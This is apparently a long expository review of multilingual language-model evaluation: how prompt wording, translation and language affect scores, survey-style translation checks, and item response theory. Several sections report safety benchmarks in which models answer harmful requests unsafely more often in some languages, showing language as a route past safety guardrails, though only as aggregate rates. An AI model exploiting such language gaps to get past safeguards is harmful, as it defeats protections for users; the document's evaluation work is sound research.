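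In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a larger change to the prompt. Ten leading models judged whether answers to questions about public issues expressed appropriate values. The dataset had 4,750 question-and-answer pairs in 14 languages. One prompt only defined the task, and the other added a rubric, a list of specific checks such as whether an answer to a disputed question left out important viewpoints.

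The rubric improved every model's overall accuracy. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst languages for seven of the ten models and widened it for the other three. The average gap fell from 16.5 percentage points to 14.7. With about 340 pairs per language, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 8 points, so the improvement in consistency was modest.

The effect of the prompt depends strongly on the language, which the averages don't show. With the rubric, GPT-5.2's accuracy in Chinese rose from 56.7% to 79.1%, moving Chinese from last place to first. Its accuracy in Spanish fell from 83.1% to 68.3%, moving Spanish from first place to second-last. The results from either prompt therefore don't establish which language GPT-5.2 is better at in general.

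The dataset may explain part of this reversal. The pairs differed across languages, and the rubric made GPT-5.2 much stricter. Its accuracy rose from 57.5% to 94.9% on inappropriate answers but fell from 92.3% to 36.9% on appropriate ones. If the Chinese set contained more inappropriate answers than the Spanish set, a stricter prompt would raise the Chinese score and lower the Spanish one, however well the model understood each language. A rubric also adds criteria, so it changes the task as well as the wording. The study suggests that a vague instruction can create or exaggerate some language gaps.

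### Factual questions and refusals

On tests with right answers, separate studies of language and wording allow a rough comparison. Uppadhyay and colleagues found a standard deviation between languages of about 8 percentage points on tests of understanding. They did not compare wordings, but in Messing's English test on MMLU, wording accounted for 0.5% of the variance in single answers. If each answer scores 0 or 1, its variance cannot exceed 0.25. The standard deviation from wording is therefore at most

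√(0.005 × 0.25) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. Changing the language seems to move accuracy more than twice as far.

The two studies used different models and questions, so the ratio is only a rough guide. It would also be smaller for a test limited to English, French and German, since much of the 8-point spread comes from languages with little text on the web. Still, rewording a question in the same language would do little about some causes of the language gap. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and they split the words of some languages into many more tokens than those of others. On reasoning tests, Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute 12.1% of the variance to differences between models in how this splitting relates to their scores.

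It is harder to tell whether language affects refusals more than rewording does. The joint testing exercise and XL-SafetyBench compared languages but not several wordings of the same request, and Messing's safety test varied the instructions to English-language judges rather than the requests. *Clash of Languages* crossed languages with prompts, but its requests were mostly harmless. Amayuelas and colleagues verified only 790 refusals among about 74,000 passages, and they treated these refusals as contamination to remove. Three models produced 84% of the refusals.

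The findings on political slant may not carry over to refusals, because a refusal is closer to a yes-or-no decision. A model that refuses a blatant request for a bomb recipe will probably do so however the user phrases it, and it will answer a question about baking bread in any language it understands. Wording and language should matter most for borderline requests, such as a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A test made up of blatant requests could therefore show little effect from either, even if both affect responses to borderline ones.

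### An experiment that would settle it

So far, the evidence supports only a limited claim that language moves results more than rewording does. Changing the language has a larger effect than changing a linking phrase or introductory line, or rewording a reasoning question in English. It probably also has a larger effect than rewording on factual tests that include low-resource languages. The claim fails for single prompts that vary as widely as those in *Clash of Languages*. It is also doubtful for the economic axis of the Political Compass, where rewording the English moved scores about as far as switching to Spanish or French.

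A suitable experiment on refusals could use 100 requests, many of them borderline. Native speakers would prepare four ordinary wordings of each request in each of eight languages, and every model would answer each wording three times. That makes 3,200 prompts and 9,600 answers per model. Each wording's score would be the percentage of its three runs in which the model refused.

Suppose, with invented figures averaged over the requests, that the variance between single runs of one wording is 1,200. Suppose also that the scores of different wordings in the same language have a variance of 900, and that the averages for different languages have a variance of 425. Each wording's score still contains a third of the run-to-run variance, and each language's average contains a quarter of the variance between wording scores. Removing the leftovers gives

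wording variance = 900 − 1,200/3 = 500

language variance = 425 − 900/4 = 200

In this example, wording matters more than language for a single prompt, with a standard deviation of 22 points compared with 14. Language matters more once the tester averages over three wordings. With one wording and one run per language, the tester would have measured a variance between languages of 200 + 500 + 1,200 = 1,900. Attributing all of it to language would give an estimate more than nine times the true value of 200.

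Eight languages would still give an imprecise estimate of the language component, much as three appraisers did in the gauge study. Even with 16 languages, *Clash of Languages* had a 95% interval of 0.2% to 2.3% of the variance for its general language effect.

The wordings should come from more than one source. For example, two of the four could be independent translations from English, and native speakers could write the other two from a description of the request. If a gap between languages appeared only in the translated prompts, that would suggest translation caused it. A gap in both kinds of prompt would be better evidence of an effect of language.

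The experiment should also control the language of the answer, which usually changes with the language of the prompt. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) varied the two separately in English and Norwegian for five models. When the prompt was in English, answers averaged 428 words in English and 204 in Norwegian. When the prompt was in Norwegian, they averaged 268 words in English and 345 in Norwegian. A tester who compared only the all-English and all-Norwegian conditions would see a difference of 83 words and miss the larger average drop in length when the prompt and answer are in different languages. For refusals, some prompts should therefore ask in Hindi for an answer in English, and others in English for an answer in Hindi.

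## Writing prompts that ask the same thing in every language

An experiment like the one just described works only if the Hindi prompts ask for the same thing as the English ones. If a translator softens a borderline request, for example, the model can look more permissive in Hindi when it has only answered a milder request.

### Four kinds of equivalence

A good answer to the English prompt "Can you give me a ballpark figure for a 15% tip on a $48 dinner?" is about $7. A Korean version can match the prompt's literal meaning, purpose, difficulty or politeness without matching all four.

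The literal meaning includes the user's request for an estimate. "Ballpark" here means approximate, but a word-for-word translator would write the Korean for "baseball stadium". A translator who drops the word also changes the request, because the user then seems to want the exact figure of $7.20.

Even a perfect translation of a prompt can miss its purpose. Koreans don't usually tip in restaurants, so if a prompt asks how much to tip, a model could sensibly reply that no tip is necessary and be marked wrong because the answer key lists a number. Testers can fix this by adaptation, which means changing names, laws, idioms or examples when a literal translation would lose the prompt's purpose. To measure arithmetic, they can ask about a 15% discount in the Korean prompt. If they want to test whether the model gives sound advice about customs, they should keep the tip and change the answer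 key.

A prompt's difficulty can change when the translator uses a rarer word or converts the currency. An exact conversion might turn $48 into 66,480 won, and 15% of that is harder to work out than 15% of 48,000 won, which keeps the 48 from the original.

Politeness, or register, is hard to match because languages express it differently. Korean verb endings show how politely the speaker is addressing the listener, so the translator has to choose a level that the English sentence doesn't specify. A blunt translation may get a shorter or more casual answer.

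Researchers divide equivalence in several ways. *Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures* (1993), an early set of guidelines for medical questionnaires, distinguishes semantic, idiomatic, experiential and conceptual equivalence. For a set of prompts written for Claude, Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, put equivalent meaning ahead of literal correspondence and also required natural phrasing, consistent register and a similar number of content words. Matching content word counts only roughly controls for difficulty, since a prompt containing 66,480 may be harder than one containing 48,000, though each counts as one number.

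### How surveys check their translations

Survey researchers faced these problems long before language models existed. *Translation* (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016), a chapter of guidelines for cross-national surveys, describes an analysis of five surveys in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States in which people rated their own health. Inconsistent translation of the answer "fair" changed the distribution of ratings. Testers run the same risk when they translate a rating scale for an LLM judge.

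The best-known check is back-translation. A translator who has not seen the original turns the Korean back into English, and the tester compares the two English texts. This lets a tester who reads no Korean catch missing sentences, wrong numbers and lost negatives. But it tends to favor literal translation. The Korean for "baseball stadium" may well come back as "ballpark", so the worst error in the tip prompt would look like a perfect match. The politeness of the Korean verb also disappears in the English, and a skilled back-translator may fix awkward phrasing without mentioning it. The 1993 guidelines relied on back-translation, but Mohler and colleagues no longer recommend it.

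In independent double translation, two translators work separately from the English and then reconcile their versions. UCSF (2010), summarizing guidelines published in 2000, notes that differences between the two versions can expose ambiguous wording in the original. For example, if one translator renders "ballpark" as "baseball stadium" and the other as "rough estimate", the tester will see that the word is ambiguous. Double translation also catches oversights and regional or personal quirks of wording. It misses errors that both translators make. For example, both may translate a prompt about tipping into Korean without considering whether people tip in Korea.

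Many survey organisations build double translation into a longer procedure called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). As Behr et al. (2020) summarise it in *Documenting Survey Translation*, a reviewer meets the two translators to reconcile their versions, someone makes the final decisions, and members of the target population then try out the questions.

The review can catch errors of scope that a dictionary would not reveal. One question in the European Social Survey said that employees often pretend to be sick. In one country's language, the single-word equivalent of "employees" covered only administrative staff, so the team used two words. Mohler and colleagues add that discussing a translation aloud helps reveal problems of register. But experts can still approve a text that ordinary people don't understand. Another translation of the same survey rendered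 "herbal remedies" as the equivalent of "phytotherapy". An independent assessor judged this correct, although most people would probably not have known the word.

Pretesting is meant to catch such mistakes. The Washington Group's *Translation Guidelines* for disability surveys recommend cognitive testing, in which researchers find out how people understand a question and arrive at an answer. Native speakers could read a prompt and say what they think the user wants and what a good reply would contain. Koreans who read the tip prompt would probably ask why the user wants to tip. The tester should run this check on people, not on the model under test, because rewriting the Korean prompts until the model's score matches its English score would remove the difference the test is meant to measure.

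A pretest with ten people will not detect a small difference in difficulty; that requires the statistical checks in the next section. Mistakes can also arise outside the translated text. The *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), from the International Test Commission, contain 18 guidelines: three on preconditions, five on test development, four on confirmation, and two each on administration, scoring and interpretation, and documentation. Testers can use the accompanying checklist to help them consider, for example, whether the scoring rule suits both languages, but finding errors still depends on the translators and reviewers.

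Testers of language models often settle for a spot check. In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate on three benchmarks and had three proficient speakers each read 50 random items. They reported no major inaccuracies. Finding no faults in 50 items is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fault rate of up to 5.8%, since

(1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

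In a test of 500 questions, that would be as many as 29 faulty ones.

Some faults are easier to prevent than to fix. Mohler and colleagues suggest doing a trial translation before the source text is final, so that the author can replace phrases that are hard to translate, such as "ballpark figure", with plainer English, such as "rough estimate". They also advise translating every version directly from the source, because a Catalan text translated from the Spanish version would inherit its mistakes.

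### Translated or locally written prompts

All these methods start from a source text, usually in English. Some researchers would rather have native speakers write new prompts for each language.

The main advantage of translation is that it keeps the items matched. If a question is hard, it is hard in both languages, and its difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. Matching also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly in each language. With two unrelated sets of questions, the difference between the scores has a standard error of

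√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 2.5 points

If the questions are matched and the results correlate at 0.6, the variance is multiplied by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the standard error falls to 1.6 points. With unmatched sets, asking more questions reduces the random error but doesn't correct for one set being harder than the other.

Critics say that translating prompts produces unnatural phrasing and foreign settings, such as tipping in a Korean restaurant. A model's score on such prompts may not predict how well it serves Korean users, who wouldn't write them. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a paper on comparing models across languages, cites a review of more than 2,000 multilingual benchmarks, which found that scores on locally written tests match people's preferences better than scores on translated tests do.

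Scores on local tests are hard to compare across languages. Several countries have their own versions of MMLU, the general-knowledge test, but equal scores on the Korean and Indonesian versions do not mean equal ability, because nobody has matched their difficulty. Some tasks do not exist in every language. Chinese verbs do not change with the subject, for example, so subject-verb agreement cannot be tested in Chinese. The prompts in XL-SafetyBench concern local matters in each country, which made the test realistic but also meant that it could not separate the effect of language from that of country.

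The better choice depends on the subject. *Apples to Apples?* suggests that well-translated mathematics questions may allow fair comparisons, since their content depends little on culture. Questions about law, family or etiquette are much less likely to remain equivalent after translation.

A compromise is to write a shared specification and have native speakers produce a prompt that meets it. Survey researchers also mix translated questions with different ones for different countries. For the tip prompt, the specification could look like this:

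| Same in every language | Up to the local writer |
|---|---|
| The user wants a rough 15% of a restaurant bill | Whether it is a tip, a discount or a service charge |
| The bill has the digits 48, followed by zeros if necessary | The currency |
| The request is polite, as to a stranger | The verb form and any idiom |
| An answer within 5% of the exact figure is correct | How people write the amount |

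The specification shows the adaptation, so a reviewer can object that a discount is not a fair substitute for a tip. Writers also have to make each change throughout the task, including in any tools. In the joint exercise on agents, tools could fail when a name was changed in the task but not in the tools.

Two prompts can meet the same specification and still differ in difficulty, so local adaptation makes prompts less closely matched across languages. A tester with the resources should use both kinds of prompt, as in the experiment proposed for refusals, and report the results separately.

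### What translated phrasing does to scores

A translated question can be harder even when its meaning is intact, because the phrasing is unusual. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured this effect without changing the language of the test. They translated four English benchmarks into Spanish and back, then gave both English versions to models trained only on English text. The table shows how many percentage points the scores changed for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

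| Benchmark | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | −1.5 | −2.4 | −3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | −0.5 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −1.1 | −2.0 | −3.1 |
| Natural Questions (questions from web searches) | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.9 |

Scores fell on three benchmarks, and the largest model lost the most on each. But scores on Natural Questions rose, so translating a test through another language does not always make it harder.

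These losses are about as large as some differences that testers attribute to language. The researchers also trained English and Spanish models on the same content, with the Spanish text machine-translated from the English. On HellaSwag, the Spanish models scored 2.3 to 4.0 points lower in Spanish than the English models in English. One can't subtract the losses in the table from that gap, because the back-translated questions were translated twice and the Spanish ones only once. Some of the losses may come from mistranslations rather than odd phrasing. Still, a gap of two or three points between an original test and its translation is weak evidence that a model is worse in the second language.

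### Paraphrases, translations and the same information

Even careful translators have to choose among several correct versions of a sentence. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) showed that this choice can reverse a comparison between languages. The study measured how well small models predicted a text, rather than how they answered questions. It used negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. Researchers often compare languages this way on translated sentences, assuming that the same meaning makes the comparison fair.

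The test used about 2,000 English news sentences, each with two independent German translations and two paraphrases of those translations that changed the wording as much as possible. If all four German versions are easier to predict than the English sentence, or all four are harder, the tester gets the same result with any of them. For about half of the sentences, however, the English score fell between the German ones, so which language looked easier depended on the version used.

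Averaging helped, but not in every case. With separate English and German models, the four German sets averaged 6.43 to 6.64 per token, compared with 6.91 for English, so German looked easier with any of them. Poelman and de Lhoneux then put the easiest German version of every sentence into one set and the hardest into another. These sets averaged 5.89 and 7.23, one below the English average and one above it. A tester is unlikely to assemble such extreme sets by accident, so this result shows the possible effect of wording on a comparison rather than its usual effect.

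*Apples to Apples?* disputes the use of paraphrases, arguing that they are freer than translations and often carry different information. "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowing the rules, while "Can you play chess?" might also be about whether the person has a board or whether now is a good time. On this view, variation among paraphrases is no reason to distrust comparisons between translations.

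The paper repeated the experiment with only the two independent translations and summed the negative log-likelihood over each sentence. English was then easier than German with either translation, and with sets made from the easier or the harder translation of each sentence. The ranking was unstable with small samples but settled at around 500 sentences.

The direction of the result had reversed, since the per-token averages had made German look easier. The way of counting can do this by itself. If an English sentence has 20 tokens that average 6.9 and its German translation has 23 that average 6.5 (the token counts are invented), German is easier per token but harder per sentence:

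20 × 6.9 = 138

23 × 6.5 = 149.5

*Apples to Apples?* changed both the measure and the set of German sentences, so its stable ranking does not prove that the paraphrases caused the earlier instability. The paper acknowledges that including the paraphrases could still put the easiest German set below English, and that translations too can differ in the information they contain. It tested only English and German.

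Neither paraphrases nor translations therefore guarantee identical information. The chess example is a good reason to check every rewording against the specification, particularly in safety tests, where "How do I" and "Could someone" may imply different intentions. The figure of 500 sentences applies to predicting text and is not a target for other tests, but it suggests that a dozen prompts are too few to average out the quirks of individual translations.

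### Which parts of the prompt to translate

A prompt often includes a system instruction, which the developer places before the user's message, along with the question and sometimes a set of answer options. Translating only some of these parts can affect the result.

The system instruction seems to matter least. Zhang and colleagues tested 1,000 system instructions on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using questions in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. They compared English instructions with instructions translated into the question's language.

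| | English instruction | Same language as question |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| Standard deviation between languages | 10.4 points | 10.0 points |
| Questions with the same answer in all five languages | 26.5% | 26.8% |

Translated instructions were slightly better on every measure, but the researchers consider the difference small enough that a developer can reasonably keep a single English instruction. The study tested general instructions about role, style or ways of reasoning. It did not test an English safety policy with detailed exceptions, which might not work as well with Hindi questions. It also did not compare translated with untranslated questions or answer options.

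The answer options need as much care as the question. When Janeiro and colleagues replaced only the correct answers on ARC-Easy with paraphrases that their smallest English model scored highly, its accuracy rose by about 8 points. When they reworded only the wrong answers, it fell by about 12. An ordinary translation would have a smaller effect because its wording isn't selected for high scores. But a translator who makes the correct answer sound natural and the wrong ones clumsy could still give the answer away.

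Even the labels around a question can affect a model's score. Testing software often puts the English words "Question" and "Answer" around questions in other languages. Replacing them with "Pregunta" and "Respuesta" raised the small Spanish model's accuracy on ARC-Easy from 66.3% to 67.6% and narrowed its gap with the English model from 5.3 points to 4.0. The Spanish model was trained only on Spanish text, so the effect is probably smaller for a model trained on both languages.

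A company testing its own product should match the product's setup. If its Hindi users will write to a model with an English system instruction, the test should keep that instruction in English. A researcher who wants to compare languages should translate every part of the prompt, or test the translated and English instructions separately, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### Twelve prompts in six languages

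Baluta, who had spent 12 years in language testing at the US Defense Language Institute, used a small, carefully matched prompt set in an April 2026 study of Claude. The set has 12 clusters, each containing the same prompt in English, French, German, Italian, Romanian and Spanish. The prompts range from simple factual questions to moral reasoning and creative writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every version three times, for a total of 216 answers.

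French answers averaged 266 words, 30% more than the German average of 205. Baluta suggests that French speakers may be getting more information, but word counts are a poor measure of that because German writes many compounds as one word, such as *Gradientenabstieg* for "gradient descent".

The answers also differed in content, in ways that an accuracy score would not measure. Claude gave a crisis line number only in German when asked how to support someone in distress. When asked how to honour an elderly relative who had died, it mentioned none of the Romanian Orthodox customs that Baluta looked for, and its Romanian advice could have been a translation from English.

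One prompt was deliberately ambiguous: "They said it would be better if we didn't come. What should we do?" In German, Claude asked for clarification in all three runs and gave no advice. Baluta describes the Spanish answers inconsistently, saying in one passage that Claude chose an interpretation and gave advice, and in another that it listed several interpretations and asked for more context.

The study tested one model during one week in six European languages with plentiful text, and only Baluta judged the content of the answers. It also used only one wording in each language, so a difference between German and Spanish could come from how Baluta phrased one of the prompts.

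### Several wordings in each language

Baluta attributes the German requests for clarification to a cultural preference for precision, but an ambiguous pronoun might also explain them. At the start of a German sentence, "Sie sagten" can mean either "they said" or the polite "you said". A prompt that begins this way is more ambiguous than the English one and could make a model more likely to request clarification. Testing a second German wording that begins "Man hat uns gesagt" ("we were told") would help show whether the model tends to request clarification in German generally or was responding to that one phrase.

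If one odd translation lowers a model's Korean score by 12 points and it is the only Korean wording, the whole 12 points will look like an effect of Korean. With four wordings, it lowers the Korean average by only 3 points, and the tester can see that its score differs from the others. Two wordings would show a disagreement but not which one was odd, so three is a sensible minimum. Different translators should write them, since one person's rewordings may all repeat the same misunderstanding. English needs several wordings too, as the reworded Political Compass showed.

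Janeiro and colleagues found direct evidence that extra wordings can shrink an apparent language gap. Their multiple-choice tests calculate the probability that the model assigns to the text of each option and count the most probable option as its choice, so a correct answer in unfamiliar words can score below a wrong one. Their method, ParaEval, adds up to five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong, and scores each option by its most probable version.

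On ARC-Easy, the smallest English model beat its Spanish counterpart by 2.3 points with the standard wording and by 0.3 points with ParaEval. The gap narrowed steadily as the pool of paraphrases grew, from 2.3 points with one wording to 0.5 with 13. ParaEval also removed most of the gap between two English models, one trained on original text and the other on the same text translated into Spanish and back. On ARC-Easy, that gap fell from 2.3 points to 0.1, so differences in phrasing can produce a gap of this size within one language.

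The result depends on how the tester combines scores across wordings. When Janeiro and colleagues averaged the log probabilities over the paraphrases instead of using the best paraphrase, the gap between English and Spanish grew to 4.8 points. They prefer to use the best wording because they want to know whether the model has learned a fact in any form. A safety tester needs to know whether any wording makes the model fail. If a model refuses a dangerous request in three Korean wordings but complies with a fourth, its best result hides the failure, so the tester should report both the average and the worst result.

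## Testing whether equivalent prompts work alike across languages

A correct translation can pass review by native speakers and still be easier or harder than the original. In English, "How many sides does a hexagon have?" tests whether someone knows the word "hexagon". The German word is *Sechseck*, literally "six-corner", so the German question contains the answer.

Comparing scores doesn't reliably show whether a question works alike across languages. If models get a question right 80% of the time in English and 60% in German, the question may be harder in German, or the models may be worse at German. Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and questionnaires, has methods for separating these explanations, but all the methods rely on assumptions that the scores can't confirm.

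### Item response theory

Item response theory explains each answer by the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question, or item. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

probability of a correct answer = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above.

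Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so the analyst estimates both from a table of which models answered which items correctly. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table. Unlike a percentage score, the resulting ability estimate accounts for how hard the items were.

Two common extensions add parameters for each item. Discrimination multiplies (ability − difficulty), so it sets how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With a discrimination of 2, one extra unit of ability raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 88%, instead of to 73% with a discrimination of 1. A guessing parameter sets the minimum chance, such as 25% for a question with four options.

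### Why a harder language looks like a weaker model

An item shows differential item functioning if it is harder in one language than in another for test-takers of equal ability. A test whose items all work alike across languages has measurement invariance. Wallin and Huang's review of the statistical methods, *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), distinguishes a lack of invariance from a difference in scores. If models are weaker in German, they can score lower on every German item even if the test is invariant. Equal total scores don't prove invariance either, because items that are harder in German can offset items that are easier.

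Test-takers of equal ability are hard to find, because even the same model may be less able in Hindi than in English. The formula gives exactly the same probabilities whether every question is one unit harder in Hindi, or the questions are equally hard and every model is one unit weaker in Hindi. Collecting more data therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

Analysts usually assume that certain items, called anchor items, are equally hard in both languages. They can then use the difference in results on the anchors to measure the difference in the models' ability between the languages, and check whether results on other items differ by more or less.

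A badly chosen anchor distorts the results for the other questions. In an example from Wallin and Huang, adapted here to English and Hindi, three of five questions are equally hard in both languages, and the other two are easier in Hindi. The table shows what an analyst would conclude with good anchors and with a bad one.

| | Anchored on questions 1 to 3 | Anchored on question 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions 1, 2 and 3 in Hindi | Equally hard | 0.8 harder |
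| Question 4 in Hindi | 0.6 easier | 0.2 harder |
| Question 5 in Hindi | 0.8 easier | Equally hard |
| Models' ability in Hindi | Same as in English | 0.8 higher |

Both columns fit the data equally well. The only conclusion about the items that doesn't depend on the anchor is that question 5 became 0.8 units easier relative to question 1. The data can't show which of the two questions changed in difficulty.

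An analyst who knows of no good anchors can choose the solution with the smallest total of item-specific differences, ignoring their signs. The total is 1.4 in the first column and 2.6 in the second, so this rule correctly picks the first. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, show that the rule works when all items discriminate equally and more than half of them are free of differential functioning. That assumption may be fair for a carefully edited school exam, but it is riskier for a machine-translated benchmark, where one recurring fault could affect most items.

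### A model of safety in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied item response theory to refusals. A safe answer takes the place of a correct one, and a difficult prompt is one that models find hard to answer safely. Their formula is

probability of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The values below are invented, for one model and one prompt in Swahili.

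| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| θ | General safety of the model | 1.5 |
| δ | Change in the model's safety in Swahili (negative for a deficit) | −0.4 |
| β | Difficulty of the prompt in English | 0.2 |
| γ | Difficulty of Swahili for all models and prompts | 0.3 |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this one prompt in Swahili | 0.5 |
| α | Discrimination of the prompt | 2 |

The chance of a safe answer in Swahili is

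σ(2 × [(1.5 − 0.4) − (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5)]) = σ(0.2) ≈ 55%

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the chance is σ(2 × [1.5 − 0.2]) = σ(2.6), or about 93%. If τ were also zero in Swahili, the chance there would be 77%. The prompt-specific gap, τ, is the differential item functioning, and it lowers the chance further to 55%.

Because the formula has three terms for language, the identification problem arises twice. Adding 0.2 to τ for every Swahili prompt has the same effect as adding 0.2 to γ. Anchors separate τ from γ because their gaps have to stay near zero. But adding 0.2 to γ also has the same effect as subtracting 0.2 from every model's δ in Swahili, and anchors cannot separate γ from δ. The data can show that one model loses more safety in Swahili than another, but the split of the average loss between the language and the models depends on the statistician's prior assumptions.

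### Models that are least safe in English

The prompts came from MultiJail, a set of 315 requests, each written in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing about 1.9 million answers, which GPT-5.2 graded as safe or unsafe. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 answers, and their labels matched GPT-5.2's 93% and 97% of the time.

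English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from xAI's Grok family, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic. The Grok configurations gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Other families followed the more familiar pattern of doing worst in a language other than English, which for GPT models was often Swahili or Javanese.

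The researchers checked whether Grok seemed safe in Bengali only because it failed to understand the requests, the problem of garbled answers described earlier. They used another model to look for signs of incomprehension and found them in about 2% of Grok's answers. Leaving those out changed each language's failure rate by less than one percentage point. The count of 22 also barely depends on using English as the reference language. It stayed between 19 and 22 when the researchers used each of the other nine languages instead.

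It remains unknown why some model families were least safe in English. The requests were translated from English, which might have weakened them in the other languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely because translation should affect all families, not just some. They also found that 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English on a second benchmark, XSafety, this time including eight GPT configurations. But the XSafety prompts were also translated from English, and some families may be more sensitive to the original phrasing than others. Matched prompts written by native speakers of each language would be a better test.

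The result undermines the assumption that models are always less safe in languages with less training text. A tester who checked Grok only in Swahili, expecting the worst result there, would have missed its highest failure rate.

### How much mistranslation explains

Zhang, Patel and colleagues compared the prompt-specific gaps with four automatic measures of translation quality. Better translations tended to have slightly smaller gaps. The correlation was about −0.10, which means translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in the gaps.

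This figure could be too low, because the automatic measures are unreliable. Their average correlation with native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. The native speakers' ratings of 945 translated prompts had almost no correlation with the gaps (−0.01), although only one person rated the prompts in each language.

Severe mistranslations still produced some of the largest gaps. The researchers found six among the 50 largest, compared with about two expected by chance. In one, a request about stealing a car became a question about warming it up. In another, a word for illegal drugs became the word for medicine. Models refused these milder requests less often, and the difference was counted as a safety gap. A few such errors can distort the results for particular prompts but explain little of the variation among more than 2,000 gaps.

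Most large gaps therefore need another explanation. Native speakers reviewed 30 translations that they had rated as perfect but that had unusually large gaps. They judged that 12 involved a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution with no local equivalent. The sample is too small to show how common such mismatches are.

### Predicting results in an untested language

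The researchers also left out one language at a time and predicted its results from the others. A randomly chosen safe answer received a higher predicted probability of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is a good result, but it provides little information about the language terms. The score was the same without the prompt-specific gaps, which the researchers couldn't estimate for a language they had left out. The prediction worked because models that are safe in some languages tend to be safe in others, and prompts that are difficult in some languages tend to be difficult in others. The only simpler method to beat guessing used each model's average safety and scored 0.701. Zhang, Patel and colleagues did not try combining this average with each prompt's average over the other languages, which might have scored much closer to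 their result.

When the researchers instead hid a random fifth of the data, including the gaps raised the score from 0.887 to 0.939. Item response theory can therefore help a tester fill in missing results for languages already in the test, but it can't predict which prompts will cause trouble in a new language.

### Placing language in the model's ability

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) assume that a question is equally hard in every language. They use a Rasch model that gives each language model a separate ability for each language and type of question, and they fix the scale by setting the average difficulty to zero. The Rasch model has no term for a badly translated question, so any drop in Hindi scores counts as lower ability in Hindi.

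One study tested whether models can use local knowledge better in the local language. It gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. Some questions required no local knowledge, while others, mostly from regional exams, were about local culture. For each type of question, the study subtracted each model's ability in English from its ability in the local language.

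On the culture-neutral questions, the difference was negative for every highlighted model and language, averaging −0.79. At that average, a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have a 31% chance in the local language. On the cultural questions, the difference averaged +0.48 for Chinese and +0.42 for French but was negative for many other languages.

The researchers then subtracted the first difference from the second, to remove general skill in the language. For Telugu and Nepali, for example,

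−0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95

The result was positive in 98% of cases. The paper concludes that models can usually access local knowledge better in the local language, but that their weaker command of the language hides this advantage.

That conclusion depends on the assumption of equal difficulty. The culture-neutral questions were originally in English, and the cultural ones were originally in the local language. Suppose translation makes any question harder by an amount t. Let p be the model's general advantage in the local language (usually negative) and k its advantage in local knowledge. Then

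culture-neutral difference = p − t

cultural difference = p + k + t

Subtracting the first from the second leaves k + 2t, so the loss from translation counts twice instead of cancelling. Even if k were zero, a loss of 0.35 in each direction would produce an apparent knowledge advantage of 0.70, close to the averages Zhang, Fei and colleagues report.

Translation could lower scores that much, but it would be surprising. For a question that a model has an even chance of answering correctly, the drop would be almost 9 percentage points. Translating English tests into Spanish and back, as described earlier, lowered scores by at most about 4 points, although the effect could be larger for Telugu. The researchers also had native speakers check the translated cultural questions and kept only the good ones. Poor translation therefore probably explains only part of the advantage.

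The choice between the two approaches depends partly on the tester's goal. A Hindi speaker gets the same answers whether the analyst blames poor results on the language or on the language model. Someone who wants to fix a test needs a statistical model that can identify individual bad items, so they cannot assume that there are none.

### How many items change in translation

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested that assumption on two translated benchmarks. They gave 102 models the 250 mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 general-knowledge questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

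They first estimated the items' difficulty, guessing and discrimination separately in each language, and checked whether the items ranked in the same order in every language. The table gives Kendall's W, where 1 again means identical orders.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU (range over six subject areas) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.52 | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Guessing | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Discrimination | 0.18 | 0.17 to 0.28 |

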